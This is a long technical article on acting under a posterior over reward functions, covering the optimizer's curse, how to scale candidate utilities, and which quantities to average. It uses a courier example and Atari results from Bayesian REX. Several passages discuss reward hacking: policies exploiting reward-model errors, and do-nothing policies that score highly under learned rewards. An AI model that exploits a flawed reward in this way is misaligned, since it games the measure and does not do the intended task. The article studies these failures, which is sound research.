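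Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect for business decisions. It persists even when one option is clearly best. Their 2007 correction to the paper gives the average disappointment when the true values are a fixed distance apart. At a distance of 2, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.21 on average. The original paper gave this figure as 0.05.

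They recommend combining each estimate with a prior and ranking the options by posterior mean, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post on their paper, explains. In the example with ten options, the posterior mean is half the estimate, so the winner's posterior mean averages 1.09, which equals its average true value. This works because a posterior mean is the average true value given everything the agent has seen. The estimates already determine which option wins, so picking the winner adds no information, and the agent is not disappointed on average.

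The options can also be policies. J(π, R̄) is the posterior mean of policy π's return, so an agent that searches through billions of policies for the highest J(π, R̄) should still get, on average, the return it expects, but only if its posterior is right.

Halving every estimate doesn't change their order. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast rather than a bad decision. But when some estimates are noisier than others, the decision can change too. A comment on the blog post describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those labels is 60, so choosing the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50.

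Whether a Bayesian avoids the box marked 60 depends on the prior. If the prior for a box's contents is normal with mean 45 and standard deviation 5, the posterior mean for that box is about 49, and the Bayesian takes the box accurately marked 50. If the standard deviation is 8 instead, the posterior mean is about 52, and the Bayesian wrongly takes the box marked 60.

### How a wrong posterior misleads the agent

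A wrong prior does more harm as the agent searches more options. Suppose the agent choosing among the ten options believes that their true values have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. It then multiplies each estimate by 0.9 when it should multiply by 0.5, so it expects 1.96 from its choice but gets 1.09 on average. With a thousand options, it expects 4.13 and gets 2.29. The average disappointment roughly doubles, whereas with the right prior it would be zero in both cases. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address this problem in online experiments at Meta, where experimenters use the same data to select the winning treatment and to measure its effect. They warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably most of all after selection, and they adjust the correction for each experiment to reduce this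 sensitivity.

A mistake about the noise can also lead an agent to choose a worse option. Suppose ten options have careful estimates, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and ten more have sloppy ones, with a standard deviation of 3. The highest careful estimate averages 1.72, and its option is worth 1.38 on average. The highest sloppy estimate averages 4.87, but its option is worth only 0.49 on average. An agent that trusts all twenty estimates equally will usually pick an option with a sloppy estimate.

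Similarly, reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, are more reliable on answers like those in their own training data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that training can move the language model towards answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

Bayesian REX includes an example from the game Beam Rider. The researchers evaluated a policy that does nothing, which lets the game run for almost 100,000 steps until the emulator stops it. This policy had an expected return of 102.5 under the posterior but actually scored 0. The best of four partly trained players had an expected return of 57.6 and scored 2,587. The researchers suspected that the learned reward functions gave a little reward for every step of play. Averaging the sampled reward functions can't remove an error that most of them share, so an agent that fully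 maximized the posterior-mean return would prefer doing nothing to playing well.

The 2019 results for Breakout are more worrying. The agent trained on the posterior-mean reward scored 393 points and had an expected return of 88 under the posterior. A policy that never released the ball scored nothing but had an expected return of 6,256. The trained agent played well partly because its training had not found that policy.

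In both games the do-nothing policy did very badly under the least favourable 5% of sampled reward functions, so a pessimistic agent could have avoided it. More evidence also helped in the 2020 version. When the researchers added a ranked recording of each of the do-nothing and MAP policies in Breakout and sampled again, the expected return of doing nothing fell from 41.2 to −5.0.

Errors in the likelihood are harder to spot. One answer from the customer raised the courier's probability that the garden weight is 0 to about 0.78. If a neighbour repeats that answer and the courier mistakes it for independent evidence, the probability rises to 0.93. The courier then switches from Middle to Short, even though on the real evidence Short has an expected reward of 5.6 and Middle has 7.1. Groups of reward models raise a similar problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites studies in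 which models with different random seeds made the same errors once a policy began to exploit them, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody knows the true form of the likelihood for demonstrations, although it strongly shapes the posterior. They also argue that the standard form, introduced by Ramachandran and Amir, can produce updates that break the rules of Bayesian inference. They instead estimate the likelihood from the behaviour of simulated agents with known reward functions. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that comparison labels omit the rater's confidence, so a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure both produce the label "A is better".

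Researchers also have to approximate the posterior for large networks, and one common approximation removes the difference between the mean and the MAP. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the posterior's peak, so its mean equals the MAP by construction. If the real posterior has a long tail on one side, as the courier's does, an agent that plans with the approximation's mean is using the MAP reward instead of the true posterior mean. *RewardUQ* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four methods, one of which uses the Laplace approximation. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, also use a normal distribution, which they update after each answer within a small subspace of the network's parameters. Their method's calibration matched or beat that of four other Bayesian methods on simulated control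 tasks.

### Checking a posterior

Calibration is the usual test of such posteriors. A model is calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives the first option an 80% chance of winning, the first option wins about 80% of the time. In *RewardUQ*, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was below 10 percentage points for all four methods on two representative base models. No method was consistently the best. The smaller model was slightly overconfident in its more confident predictions.

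This test is too strict for an agent that plans with the posterior mean, because an overconfident posterior with the right mean does no harm to the current choice, although it will respond too little to the next piece of evidence. The test is also too lenient, because a model can be well calibrated across a fixed set of answers and badly wrong about the few that an optimizer seeks out. Stated uncertainty is also difficult to judge from individual errors. *POETS* (2026) proves that even if a model's variances are exactly right and its errors are normal, the correlation between variance and squared error is at most 0.577.

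Correcting a model's probabilities after training may not be enough. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that three standard corrections, fitted to held-out data, had little effect on models that score the individual steps of a solution. A second network did better. It learned from the same held-out data how far to trust an ensemble of reward models, and it reduced the average squared error of the predicted probabilities to 0.123, compared with 0.167 for a strong rival method.

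*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests whether a reward stays calibrated while the policy is changing. The researchers calibrated a reward on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Across the 25,600 answers in each training run, the reward tracked the new model's true accuracy about twice as closely as a comparison reward did, and its average never rose above that accuracy. However, the trained model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers could check every answer against an answer key, which isn't available for a posterior over what a person wants.

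## Candidate rewards must share a scale

The courier measures both candidate rewards in minutes saved, but the customer's preferences don't require that unit. If a utility function u describes what someone prefers, then so does au + b, for any positive number a and any number b. The expected utility of every gamble changes from E[u] to aE[u] + b, which leaves the gambles in the same order. Decision theorists say that utility is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. The values of a and b don't affect the choices of an agent with a single reward function, but they can affect the choices of an agent that averages several.

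Suppose the agent multiplies the value of every option under candidate Rᵢ by aᵢ and then adds bᵢ. If pᵢ is the candidate's probability, policy π now scores

p₁a₁J(π, R₁) + p₂a₂J(π, R₂) + … + (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …)

The bracketed term is the same for every policy, so added constants don't affect the ranking by expected reward, although they can matter to a risk-averse agent. The multipliers scale the returns, so they can change which policy ranks first.

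A relaxed customer has a garden weight of 0, and a strict customer has a garden weight of −4. The courier still assigns a probability of 0.8 to the customer being relaxed and 0.2 to the customer being strict, but now multiplies the strict customer's reward function by some number before averaging the two functions.

| Multiplier on the strict reward | Short | Middle | Long | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
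| 1/4 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 4.25 | Short |
| 1 | 6 | 7.2 | 5 | Middle |
| 20 | −32 | 22.4 | 24 | Long |

Middle is best for any multiplier between 4/7 and 12. A strict customer would make the same choices in all three rows, even between gambles, so we cannot tell from those choices which row is right.

Multiplying a candidate has the same effect on the ranking as changing its odds. A multiplier of 20 raises the odds of a strict customer from 1:4 to 20:4, a probability of 5/6, which is above the 3/4 at which Long becomes best. A multiplier of 1/4 lowers the probability to 1/17, below the 1/8 at which Short takes over. The courier's choice depends only on the product of probability and scale, so an arbitrary scale can undo careful work on the probabilities. (A courier who plans with the MAP reward avoids this problem, because the relaxed reward is the more probable of the two whatever its units.)

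Adding the same constant to the value of every policy doesn't change which policy is best, but adding it to the reward in every state can, because some policies run longer than others. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward in every state adds 10 to the return of a policy that runs forever, but only 1.9 to the return of one that finishes after two steps. A small constant added to the reward in every state may explain why the do-nothing policy has a high expected return in Beam Rider.

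### Boutilier's condition

The result of averaging over utility functions depends on how the agent represents each function. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) used the basic axioms of decision theory to study when such averaging leads to sensible decisions. Houlding (2008) describes the resulting condition, called extremum equivalence, in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*. All the candidate utility functions must have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and neither outcome's value may differ between candidates.

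The argument uses standard gambles, which offer some chance of the best outcome and otherwise give the worst. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of any other outcome is the chance of the best outcome at which the person is indifferent between that other outcome and the gamble. Suppose an outcome has utility 0.5 under a candidate with probability 0.8, and utility 0.9 under a candidate with probability 0.2. The agent can then treat the outcome as a two-stage gamble, in which the first stage settles which candidate is right and the second gives the best outcome with probability 0.5 or 0.9. The chance of the best outcome is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, which is also the expected expected utility. The best outcome has higher utility than the worst under every candidate, so a higher chance of it is better whichever candidate is right.

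The argument needs two prizes that all the candidates rank the same way. The courier's three routes don't provide them, because Short is best for a relaxed customer and worst for a strict one. Houlding considers extremum equivalence unreasonable for many decisions, such as that of a shopper who has eaten apples but never a banana and may turn out to prefer either.

Candidate rewards can agree on the best and worst outcomes but differ on the size of the gap between them. Suppose the courier adds two imaginary deliveries. The best saves 20 minutes and crosses no garden, and the worst saves no time and crosses 5 metres. Both customers agree on this ranking, but the gap is worth 20 minutes to a relaxed customer and 40 to a strict one. Setting the extremes to 1 and 0 therefore halves the strict reward relative to the relaxed one, and Short narrowly beats Middle, by 0.45 to 0.44. If the worst outcome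 is instead a lost parcel, which either customer would count as 40 minutes lost, the gap is 60 minutes for both and Middle wins. Both versions satisfy extremum equivalence, but in each the two-stage gamble works only if the courier accepts that getting the best outcome instead of the worst matters equally to both possible customers.

*Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) raises the same difficulty about comparing different people. Analysts usually set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0, but the worst outcome need not be equally bad for everyone. Two patients might both rank a miscarriage as the worst outcome, even though it would be far worse for one of them.

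The condition also restricts preference elicitation, which means asking people what they want. The interviewer must first find one outcome that the person would certainly like best and another that they would certainly like least. Later questions can then be about gambles between the two. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, had already designed an automated interviewer that asks such questions and averages over utility functions that run from 0 to 1. Boutilier concedes in a footnote that the average requires "calibration assumptions" and suggests that "the disquieted reader" treat utility as expected monetary value. This gives every candidate utility function the same unit, but only by assuming that money is equally valuable under all of them.

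### Gambles over tastes

Houlding sets the scale when the candidates disagree about the best and worst outcomes. The decision maker ranks pairs of an outcome and a taste, giving the best pair 1 and the worst 0. Any other pair's value is the probability p that makes it as good as a gamble with probability p of the best pair and the worst pair otherwise. The decision maker needs to value only the best and worst outcomes under each candidate this way, because those two values fix the candidate's multiplier and constant.

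In Houlding's example, a patient must choose between treatments with different side effects and recovery times. Each treatment has a score from 0 to 1 for mildness of side effects, s, and another for speed of recovery, t. The patient may turn out to care only about recovery, with utility t, or about both, with utility 0.5s + 0.5t. The best pair is a perfect treatment for a patient who cares only about recovery, and the worst pair is the worst treatment for the same patient. Suppose the patient judges that a perfect treatment would be worth 0.7 to someone who cares about both, and the worst treatment 0.2. Then the utility function for someone who cares about both becomes 0.5 × (0.5s + 0.5t) + 0.2. (Houlding prints 0.4 and 0.3 in place of 0.5 and 0.2, but those numbers do not fit the two judgements.)

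Halving this candidate can change the choice of treatment. Suppose the two tastes are equally likely. Treatment A has s = 0.2 and t = 0.8, while treatment B has s = 1 and t = 0.6. If both utility functions run from 0 to 1, B has the higher expected utility, 0.70 to A's 0.65. On Houlding's scale, A has the higher expected utility, 0.625 to B's 0.60.

Nobody can offer the patient these gambles, since patients can't choose their tastes or draw them at random. Houlding accepts this and adds that someone who could compare all combinations of outcome and taste would have little need for a theory of uncertain preferences. One suggestion is to describe each taste by comparison with something familiar, such as "bananas are just as nice as my favourite food".

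The Bolker-Jeffrey version of expected utility theory does not need impossible gambles. It requires only preferences between propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", and people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. But Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that utility in this theory is unique only up to a fractional linear transformation, which allows more freedom than choosing a multiplier and a constant. Avoiding impossible gambles therefore leaves the scale even less fixed.

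### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists face the same problem when they add up different people's utilities. John Harsanyi proved a theorem about such sums in 1955, and Broome sets out its three assumptions. Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, society's preferences obey them too, and society's preferences respect unanimity. Unanimity means that society is indifferent between two prospects if everyone is, and prefers one of them if some people prefer it and the rest are indifferent. It follows from these assumptions that society's preferences have a utility function that is the sum of utility functions for the individuals.

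However, each person has infinitely many utility functions, which differ in scale. The theorem guarantees that society's utility is the sum of individual utilities for some choice of scales, but it doesn't identify that choice. If an economist first rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1, society's utility becomes a weighted sum, and the theorem doesn't determine the positive weights.

The relaxed and strict customers can take the place of the people in the theorem. If the courier's preferences between gambles obey the axioms and respect every preference the two customers share, the courier must maximize a weighted sum of the two rewards, with positive weights. All three multipliers in the table satisfy this, yet they lead to three different routes. Unanimity does exclude some routes, such as one that saved 4 minutes and crossed 1 metre of garden, which could never win because it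 would be worse than Long for either customer. But the posterior alone does not determine the weights, because each weight is a probability multiplied by a scale.

The courier's problem is easier than society's in two ways. First, the relaxed and strict customers are two descriptions of one person, and a minute of waiting plausibly matters about as much to that person whichever description is right. Second, the courier has only one set of beliefs about traffic. Broome shows that when people have their own beliefs about probabilities, society's preferences can meet Harsanyi's assumptions only if those beliefs agree. An agent that evaluates every candidate reward with the same model of the world meets this condition automatically.

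### The unit in comparison data

Comparisons might seem to solve the problem, because the Bradley-Terry formula does respond to scale. Doubling a reward difference of 1, for instance, raises the chance of choosing the better option from 0.73 to 0.88. A reward function fitted to real choices therefore comes out with a definite size. Its unit comes from the noise in the answers, which is easier to see when the formula includes it explicitly:

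P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))/τ))

The temperature τ measures how erratic the answers are. If R and τ both double, every probability stays the same. For example, a person might choose the quicker of two deliveries 88% of the time when the difference is one minute. That person may value a minute at 2 with τ = 1, or at 1 with τ = 0.5, and more comparisons would not separate these cases. The formula is usually written with τ = 1, which makes the noise level the unit of reward. Demonstrations have the same ambiguity, because Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood stays the same if the reward doubles and α halves.

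*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) argues that the sensible recommendation, given a decision maker's answers so far, is the option with the highest posterior expected utility. If the answers are comparisons, utility is measured in units of the noise in those answers, so the average is fair only if the noise is the same under every candidate utility function.

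Suppose strict customers answer four times as erratically as relaxed ones, perhaps because the question annoys them. A courier who assumes τ = 1 for everyone will represent a strict customer with weights of 0.25 per minute and −1 per metre instead of 1 and −4. This is the 1/4 multiplier from the table, so the courier takes Short. The trade-off between minutes and garden is still correct, but the strict customer counts for less because their answers were careless. Careless answers may come from weak preferences or from tiredness, and the formula treats both alike.

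An agent that is unsure of the noise is therefore unsure of the unit, and averaging alone cannot resolve this uncertainty. Suppose the courier gives even odds to multipliers of 1/4 and 20 on the strict reward. The average multiplier is about 10.1, so Middle wins. But the courier could instead leave the strict reward alone and multiply the relaxed reward by 4 or 1/20. The average multiplier is then about 2.0, so Short wins. Both calculations use the same ratios and odds but hold a different customer's unit fixed, so the courier has to decide which unit to fix before averaging.

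If the customer chooses the same option ten times out of ten, the prior has to set the scale of the reward. The likelihood of those answers is 0.62 for a reward difference of 3 and 0.98 for a difference of 6, and it keeps rising as the difference grows, so only the prior stops the fitted reward from growing without limit.

Comparisons also leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined. When two video clips have the same length, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises both totals equally and does not change the predicted choice. But the constant matters if an agent trained on these comparisons is given a task that it can end early or prolong.

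### Ways of setting the scale

Researchers often rescale the weights themselves. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this in two ways, scaling the weights to sum to 1 or the weight vector to have length 1. The paper calls these equivalent, which is true for a single utility function because both keep the same trade-offs, but they can rank options differently when utility functions are averaged. If the courier's probability of a strict customer were 0.4, scaling the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1 would favour Short over Middle by 5.20 to 5.12, while scaling the weight vectors to length 1 would favour Middle over Short by 5.19 to 5.03.

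Another common method scales each candidate by its values instead of its weights. It subtracts the value of the worst outcome and divides by the gap between best and worst, so values run from 0 to 1, as in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015). *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls this scaling customary. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) also uses utilities between 0 and 1, to combine different people's preferences. A third method divides each candidate by the standard deviation of its values, giving each a variance of 1. Christiano and colleagues normalized their reward predictors separately before averaging them.

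These methods give the courier different answers, even with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Some rows of the next table add a fourth route, Detour, which neither customer would want. It takes 20 minutes longer than the ordinary road and crosses no garden.

| How the courier scales the candidates | Resulting multiplier on the strict reward | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| A minute saved is worth 1 | 1 | Middle |
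| Sizes of weights sum to 1, garden in metres | 0.20 | Short |
| Sizes of weights sum to 1, garden in centimetres | 0.96 | Middle |
| Best route 1, worst route 0 | 0.33 | Short |
| The same, with Detour on the list | 1.20 | Middle |
| Variance of 1 across the routes | 0.30 | Short |
| The same, with Detour on the list | 1.17 | Middle |

Scaling the weights makes the decision depend on whether the courier measures the garden in metres or centimetres, while scaling by range or variance makes it depend on which bad options are on the list. Each method also assumes something about the customer. Scaling by range, for example, assumes that the choice of route matters as much overall to a relaxed customer as to a strict one. But a strict customer may have more at stake, and scaling by range would remove that difference.

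The courier example also uses a reference option, a minute saved, which has the same value under both candidates. This choice is substantive too, because a different reference option can change which route scores highest. Suppose a relaxed customer had a garden weight of −0.25 instead of 0. If a minute saved is worth 1 to both customers, Middle scores 7 and the other two routes score 5. If the courier instead assumes that a metre of trampled garden has a value of −1 for both customers, a minute is worth 4 to a relaxed customer and 0.25 to a strict one. Short then scores 27.5, Middle 25 and Long 16.25.

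A reference option is still easier to defend than the other methods, because it makes explicit what the candidates are assumed to have in common, which people can then dispute. It is most convincing when the reference has little to do with the disputed taste. The courier can infer little about how much someone dislikes waiting from whether they care about their garden, so a minute of waiting is a better reference than a metre of garden.

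The scale can be approximate. In the original example, Middle stays best as long as a minute matters between 4/7 and 12 times as much to a strict customer as to a relaxed one. The courier can defend the claim that the ratio falls in this range without settling its exact value. If plausible ratios extended beyond the range, the posterior would not be enough to choose a route.

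## Which quantity has to be averaged

Some learning systems store quantities other than rewards, such as the parameters of a formula for the reward or the probability that a person will prefer one answer to another. The theorem uses the average of the rewards themselves, and averaging these other quantities instead can change the agent's choice.

### Parameters of the reward

Suppose an option has reward θ², where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the alternative is a sure reward of 1.5. The average of θ is 1, so an agent that averages θ first scores the option at 1² = 1 and takes the sure reward. But the option's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 4, which averages to 2, so the agent should have taken the option.

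Jensen's inequality gives the direction of this error. If a function f is convex (its graph curves upwards), the average of f(θ) is at least as large as f applied to the average of θ. The inequality is reversed if f is concave (its graph curves downwards). The two are equal if f is a straight line, which is why the robot in the paperclip example could put the mean of θ into its formula. For θ², the gap is the variance of θ, which is 1 here. The spread of θ therefore affects the best choice, so an agent certain that θ is 1 should take the sure 1.5, unlike the uncertain agent. This is consistent with the theorem, because the two agents have different mean rewards even though they have the same mean parameter.

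The same error can send the courier down the wrong route. Suppose the courier's software stores the customer's sensitivity θ and computes the garden weight as −θ². A sensitivity of 0 has probability 0.8 and a sensitivity of 2 has probability 0.2, so the garden weights are 0 and −4 as before. The average sensitivity is 0.4, which gives a garden weight of −0.16 instead of the mean weight of −0.8. Short then scores 9.2 and Middle 7.84, so the software recommends Short. The mean parameter, unlike the mean reward, depends on how a programmer labels the candidates.

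A reward that is nonlinear in the features, rather than in an uncertain parameter, does not cause this problem. Levine, Popović and Koltun learned such rewards in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. In one test, the learner had to infer rewards on a grid containing coloured objects. A cell was good if it was within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, bad if it was near only the first colour, and neutral otherwise. With 16 or more demonstrations, policies based on the learned rewards did as well as policies based on the true ones.

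Their algorithm finds the most probable rewards at a selection of cells and the most probable settings of the kernel, the function that determines how strongly the rewards of similar cells are correlated. It then fills in the remaining cells with the mean of the Gaussian process. If the selected rewards and kernel settings are right, then by the theorem, planning with this mean works as well as planning with the whole normal distribution. But the algorithm doesn't average over the selected rewards or the settings, so it is partly a MAP method. If the kernel were known, averaging the selected rewards would be enough, because the filled-in rewards are a linear function of the selected ones. But they depend nonlinearly on the kernel settings, so using the average settings would generally give the wrong mean reward.

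### Weights and outputs of neural networks

A neural network's output is nonlinear in its weights, so averaging the weights of several reward networks generally doesn't give their mean reward. For example, suppose a network with weights a and b assigns a reward of a × b × x to an input x. Weights of 2 and 2 give 4x, as do weights of −2 and −2, so if these two networks are equally likely, the mean reward is 4x. Averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, and a network with those weights assigns a reward of 0 to every input.

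Some researchers average the weights of several reward models. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up information about uncertainty in return for robustness. The merged network may be a good reward model, but the theorem doesn't show that its output is the posterior mean.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model with a similar product. One list of numbers gives how strongly each of many factors is present in an answer, another gives how much each factor counts, and the reward is the sum of their products. Both lists are uncertain and contain no negative numbers. Suppose there is one factor, and the two numbers are equally likely to be 1 and 4 or 4 and 1. The reward is 4 either way, but the product of the averages is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Duan and colleagues approximate the posterior by treating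 the two lists as independent, which makes the average product equal to the product of the averages. They can therefore calculate the average reward from the averages of the two lists, but only because the approximation leaves out any correlation between the lists.

Another way to avoid the problem is to place a posterior only over the weights of the network's last layer, whose output is a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this with about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model. Averaging these last-layer weights gives the same reward as averaging the outputs, but the posterior doesn't include uncertainty about the features.

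*RewardUQ* includes one method of this type. Its other three methods produce several rewards for each answer and average them. The rewards come from separate small networks, separate sets of added weights, or one network with random parts switched off. Two of the three also push each member's rewards towards zero during training. Otherwise, one member could add 5 to every answer's reward and another could subtract 5, and they would appear to disagree strongly.

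A plain average of an ensemble's outputs is the posterior mean only if the members are equally probable and share a scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) normalizes its models' outputs before averaging them, because models trained on different kinds of feedback produce rewards of different sizes. The average then depends on the assumptions behind that rescaling. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for images and text, tested weighting each model by its accuracy on held-out data or by its confidence. Neither method did clearly better than a plain average.

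### Predicted preferences

Maximizing expected reward requires averaging the rewards themselves. Reward models trained on comparisons also predict how often a person would choose one answer over another, but averaging these predictions can favor a different answer. Suppose the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B is 1 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. The average difference is −0.2, so B has the higher expected reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the person prefers A with probability 0.731 if the difference is 1 and 0.047 if it is −3. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these average 0.53, so a system that picks the answer with the higher predicted win rate picks A.

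The win rate barely depends on how bad a bad outcome is. If the difference of −3 became −30, A's expected reward would fall by 8.1, but its average win rate would fall by only 0.014. In the courier example, the average predicted chance that the customer would choose Short is 70% against Middle and 79% against Long, yet Middle is still the better choice. These percentages are the right forecast of what the customer would say, but the courier wants to know which route is best for the customer on average.

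This kind of reversal requires a lopsided posterior. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer's utility as a normal distribution. The probability that A beats B depends on the difference between their means divided by the combined standard deviation, so A wins more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher. But win rates against a common reference answer can still rank the answer with the lower mean first. If A beats the reference by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, it wins 98% of the time. If B beats it by 3 on average with a standard deviation of 3, B wins only 84% of the time.

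In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) put the posterior on the win probability itself. Their model gives each answer a utility, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two utilities into the posterior mean of the win probability. In the example above, the average win rate of 0.526 would correspond to a utility difference of about +0.10, so an agent that used these utilities as rewards would choose A, even though the mean reward difference is −0.2.

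The size of the utility difference also depends on how much evidence the model gets from the few example comparisons it reads before judging a new pair. At one setting of the training loss that Hong and colleagues tested, the best-fitting utility difference in favour of a preferred answer is 0.69 with one example and 2.83 with sixteen. A small difference could therefore mean either a weak preference or little evidence. The utilities can still be useful for training. On maths problems, using the model as the reward led to accuracy more than 2.5 percentage points higher than using an exact answer checker.

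### Votes

A vote discards even more information than a win rate. If two reward models each score A higher than B by 1 and a third scores B higher than A by 5, A wins the vote, but B's mean reward is higher by 1. Votes can also fail to produce a ranking, whereas averaged rewards always give a consistent order. Suppose one model ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

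Votes do have the advantage of not depending on the scale of each model's rewards, so they may be preferable when nobody can justify a common scale. They also suit a judgement with only two possible answers. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests reward models that judge whether software agents have operated a computer correctly. Its proposed method accepts a verdict only if the ensemble is unanimous, rather than by majority, and otherwise abstains. If every candidate gives one option a higher reward than another, so does their average, so the rule then matches the posterior mean. But it gives no guidance when the candidates disagree. The courier's two candidates disagree about every pair of routes, so the rule can't choose between any of them.

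Some training algorithms can unintentionally favor the answer that is more likely to have the higher reward, even if its mean reward is lower. GRPO, a common method for training language models, draws several answers to a prompt and computes an advantage for each, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. With only two answers, the advantages are always 1 and −1, however far apart the rewards are. Under the posterior from the earlier example, A's advantage is 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, so averaging the advantages gives 0.4 and training favors A. But A's mean reward is 0.2 below B's, so averaging the rewards first gives A an advantage of −1 and training favors B.

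A variant called Dr.GRPO skips the division. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) shows that, for this variant, if only the last layer of the reward model is uncertain, the posterior mean of the advantage equals the advantage computed from the mean weights. Replacing each advantage with its posterior mean therefore gives the ordinary Dr.GRPO update. This is the theorem applied to a single training step. The posterior affects training only through its mean unless the algorithm uses some other property of it.

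### Discount factors

The agent may also be unsure how much the person cares about the future. Suppose the discount factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and the choice is between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2.5 in three steps. The later reward is worth 2.5 × 0.5³ = 0.31 now if the factor is 0.5, and 2.5 × 0.9³ = 1.82 if it is 0.9. The average of these values is 1.07, which is more than 1, so the agent should wait. An agent that used the average factor of 0.7 would value the later reward at 2.5 × 0.7³ = 0.86 and take the reward of 1 now.

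The calculation assumes that a reward of 1 now is worth the same under both discount factors. If the agent instead scaled the candidates so that receiving 1 at every step forever was worth the same under both, the impatient candidate would count five times as much as before relative to the patient one, and taking the reward now would be better.

No single discount factor can replace the two. The average weight on a reward is 0.7 after one step, 0.53 after two and 0.427 after three, so it falls by 30% in the first step but by only 19% in the third. Far in the future, the candidate of 0.5 contributes almost nothing, and the average weight falls by about 10% per step. This can make the agent change its mind. Offered 1 now or 2.2 in three steps, it takes the 1, because 2.2 × 0.427 is only 0.94. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth 0.17 and 0.28, so it plans to wait for the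 larger one. If it recalculates from scratch after the ten steps, again with even odds, it abandons that plan. It avoids this if it keeps measuring every delay from the original starting point.

The theorem still holds if the agent treats time as part of the state and averages the discounted reward for each state and time. If the reward and the discount factor are both uncertain, the agent has to average their product. Schwarzer and colleagues avoid these complications by proving their version for a fixed discount factor and a given environment.

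### Uncertain dynamics

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions. If it doesn't, the quantity to average depends on whether its uncertainty about the world is linked to its uncertainty about the reward.

Suppose a guest is unsure whether a host wants visitors. A visit is worth 10 if the host does and −10 if not, and the two are equally likely. A host who wants visitors leaves the door unlocked with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't leaves it unlocked with probability 0.1. If the guest's plan is to walk in whenever the door is unlocked, its expected reward is

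0.5 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−10) = 4

If the guest multiplies the averages instead, the plan scores 0, because the door is unlocked half the time and a visit is worth 0 on average. The guest would then wrongly accept a sure reward of 2 for staying at home. The score is too low by 4, which is the covariance between the reward and the chance of getting in. To include the covariance, the guest has to average the product of the reward and the chance of getting in. No single reward function, combined with the average chance of getting in, gives the correct result for every plan.

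If the dynamics and the reward are independent, the covariance is zero, and replacing the uncertain reward with R̄ still gives the right expected return for every policy. This holds even if the agent learns about the dynamics while acting, because what it sees is not evidence about the reward. But the agent can't also replace the uncertain dynamics with their average, because returns are not linear in transition probabilities. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at each step while it runs, with γ = 0.9, and is equally likely to run forever or to stop after the first step. The return is 10 or 1, which averages 5.5. Under the averaged dynamics, the machine keeps running with probability 0.5 after each step, and the expected return is about 1.8.

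Demonstrations also tend to link a learner's beliefs about the reward and the dynamics, even if they began independent, because the expert's choices depend on both. Suppose a learner watches an expert avoid a bridge. The far side might be worthless, or it might be valuable but the bridge unsafe. The learner should now think the bridge is more likely to be unsafe if the far side is valuable. Methods that treat the dynamics as known, including Ramachandran and Amir's, avoid this problem.

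The problem is simpler for language models. Hahami and colleagues note that transitions are deterministic when a model generates text, since the next state is the text so far plus the new word. This stops being true once the model has to wait for a user's reply or another program's output.

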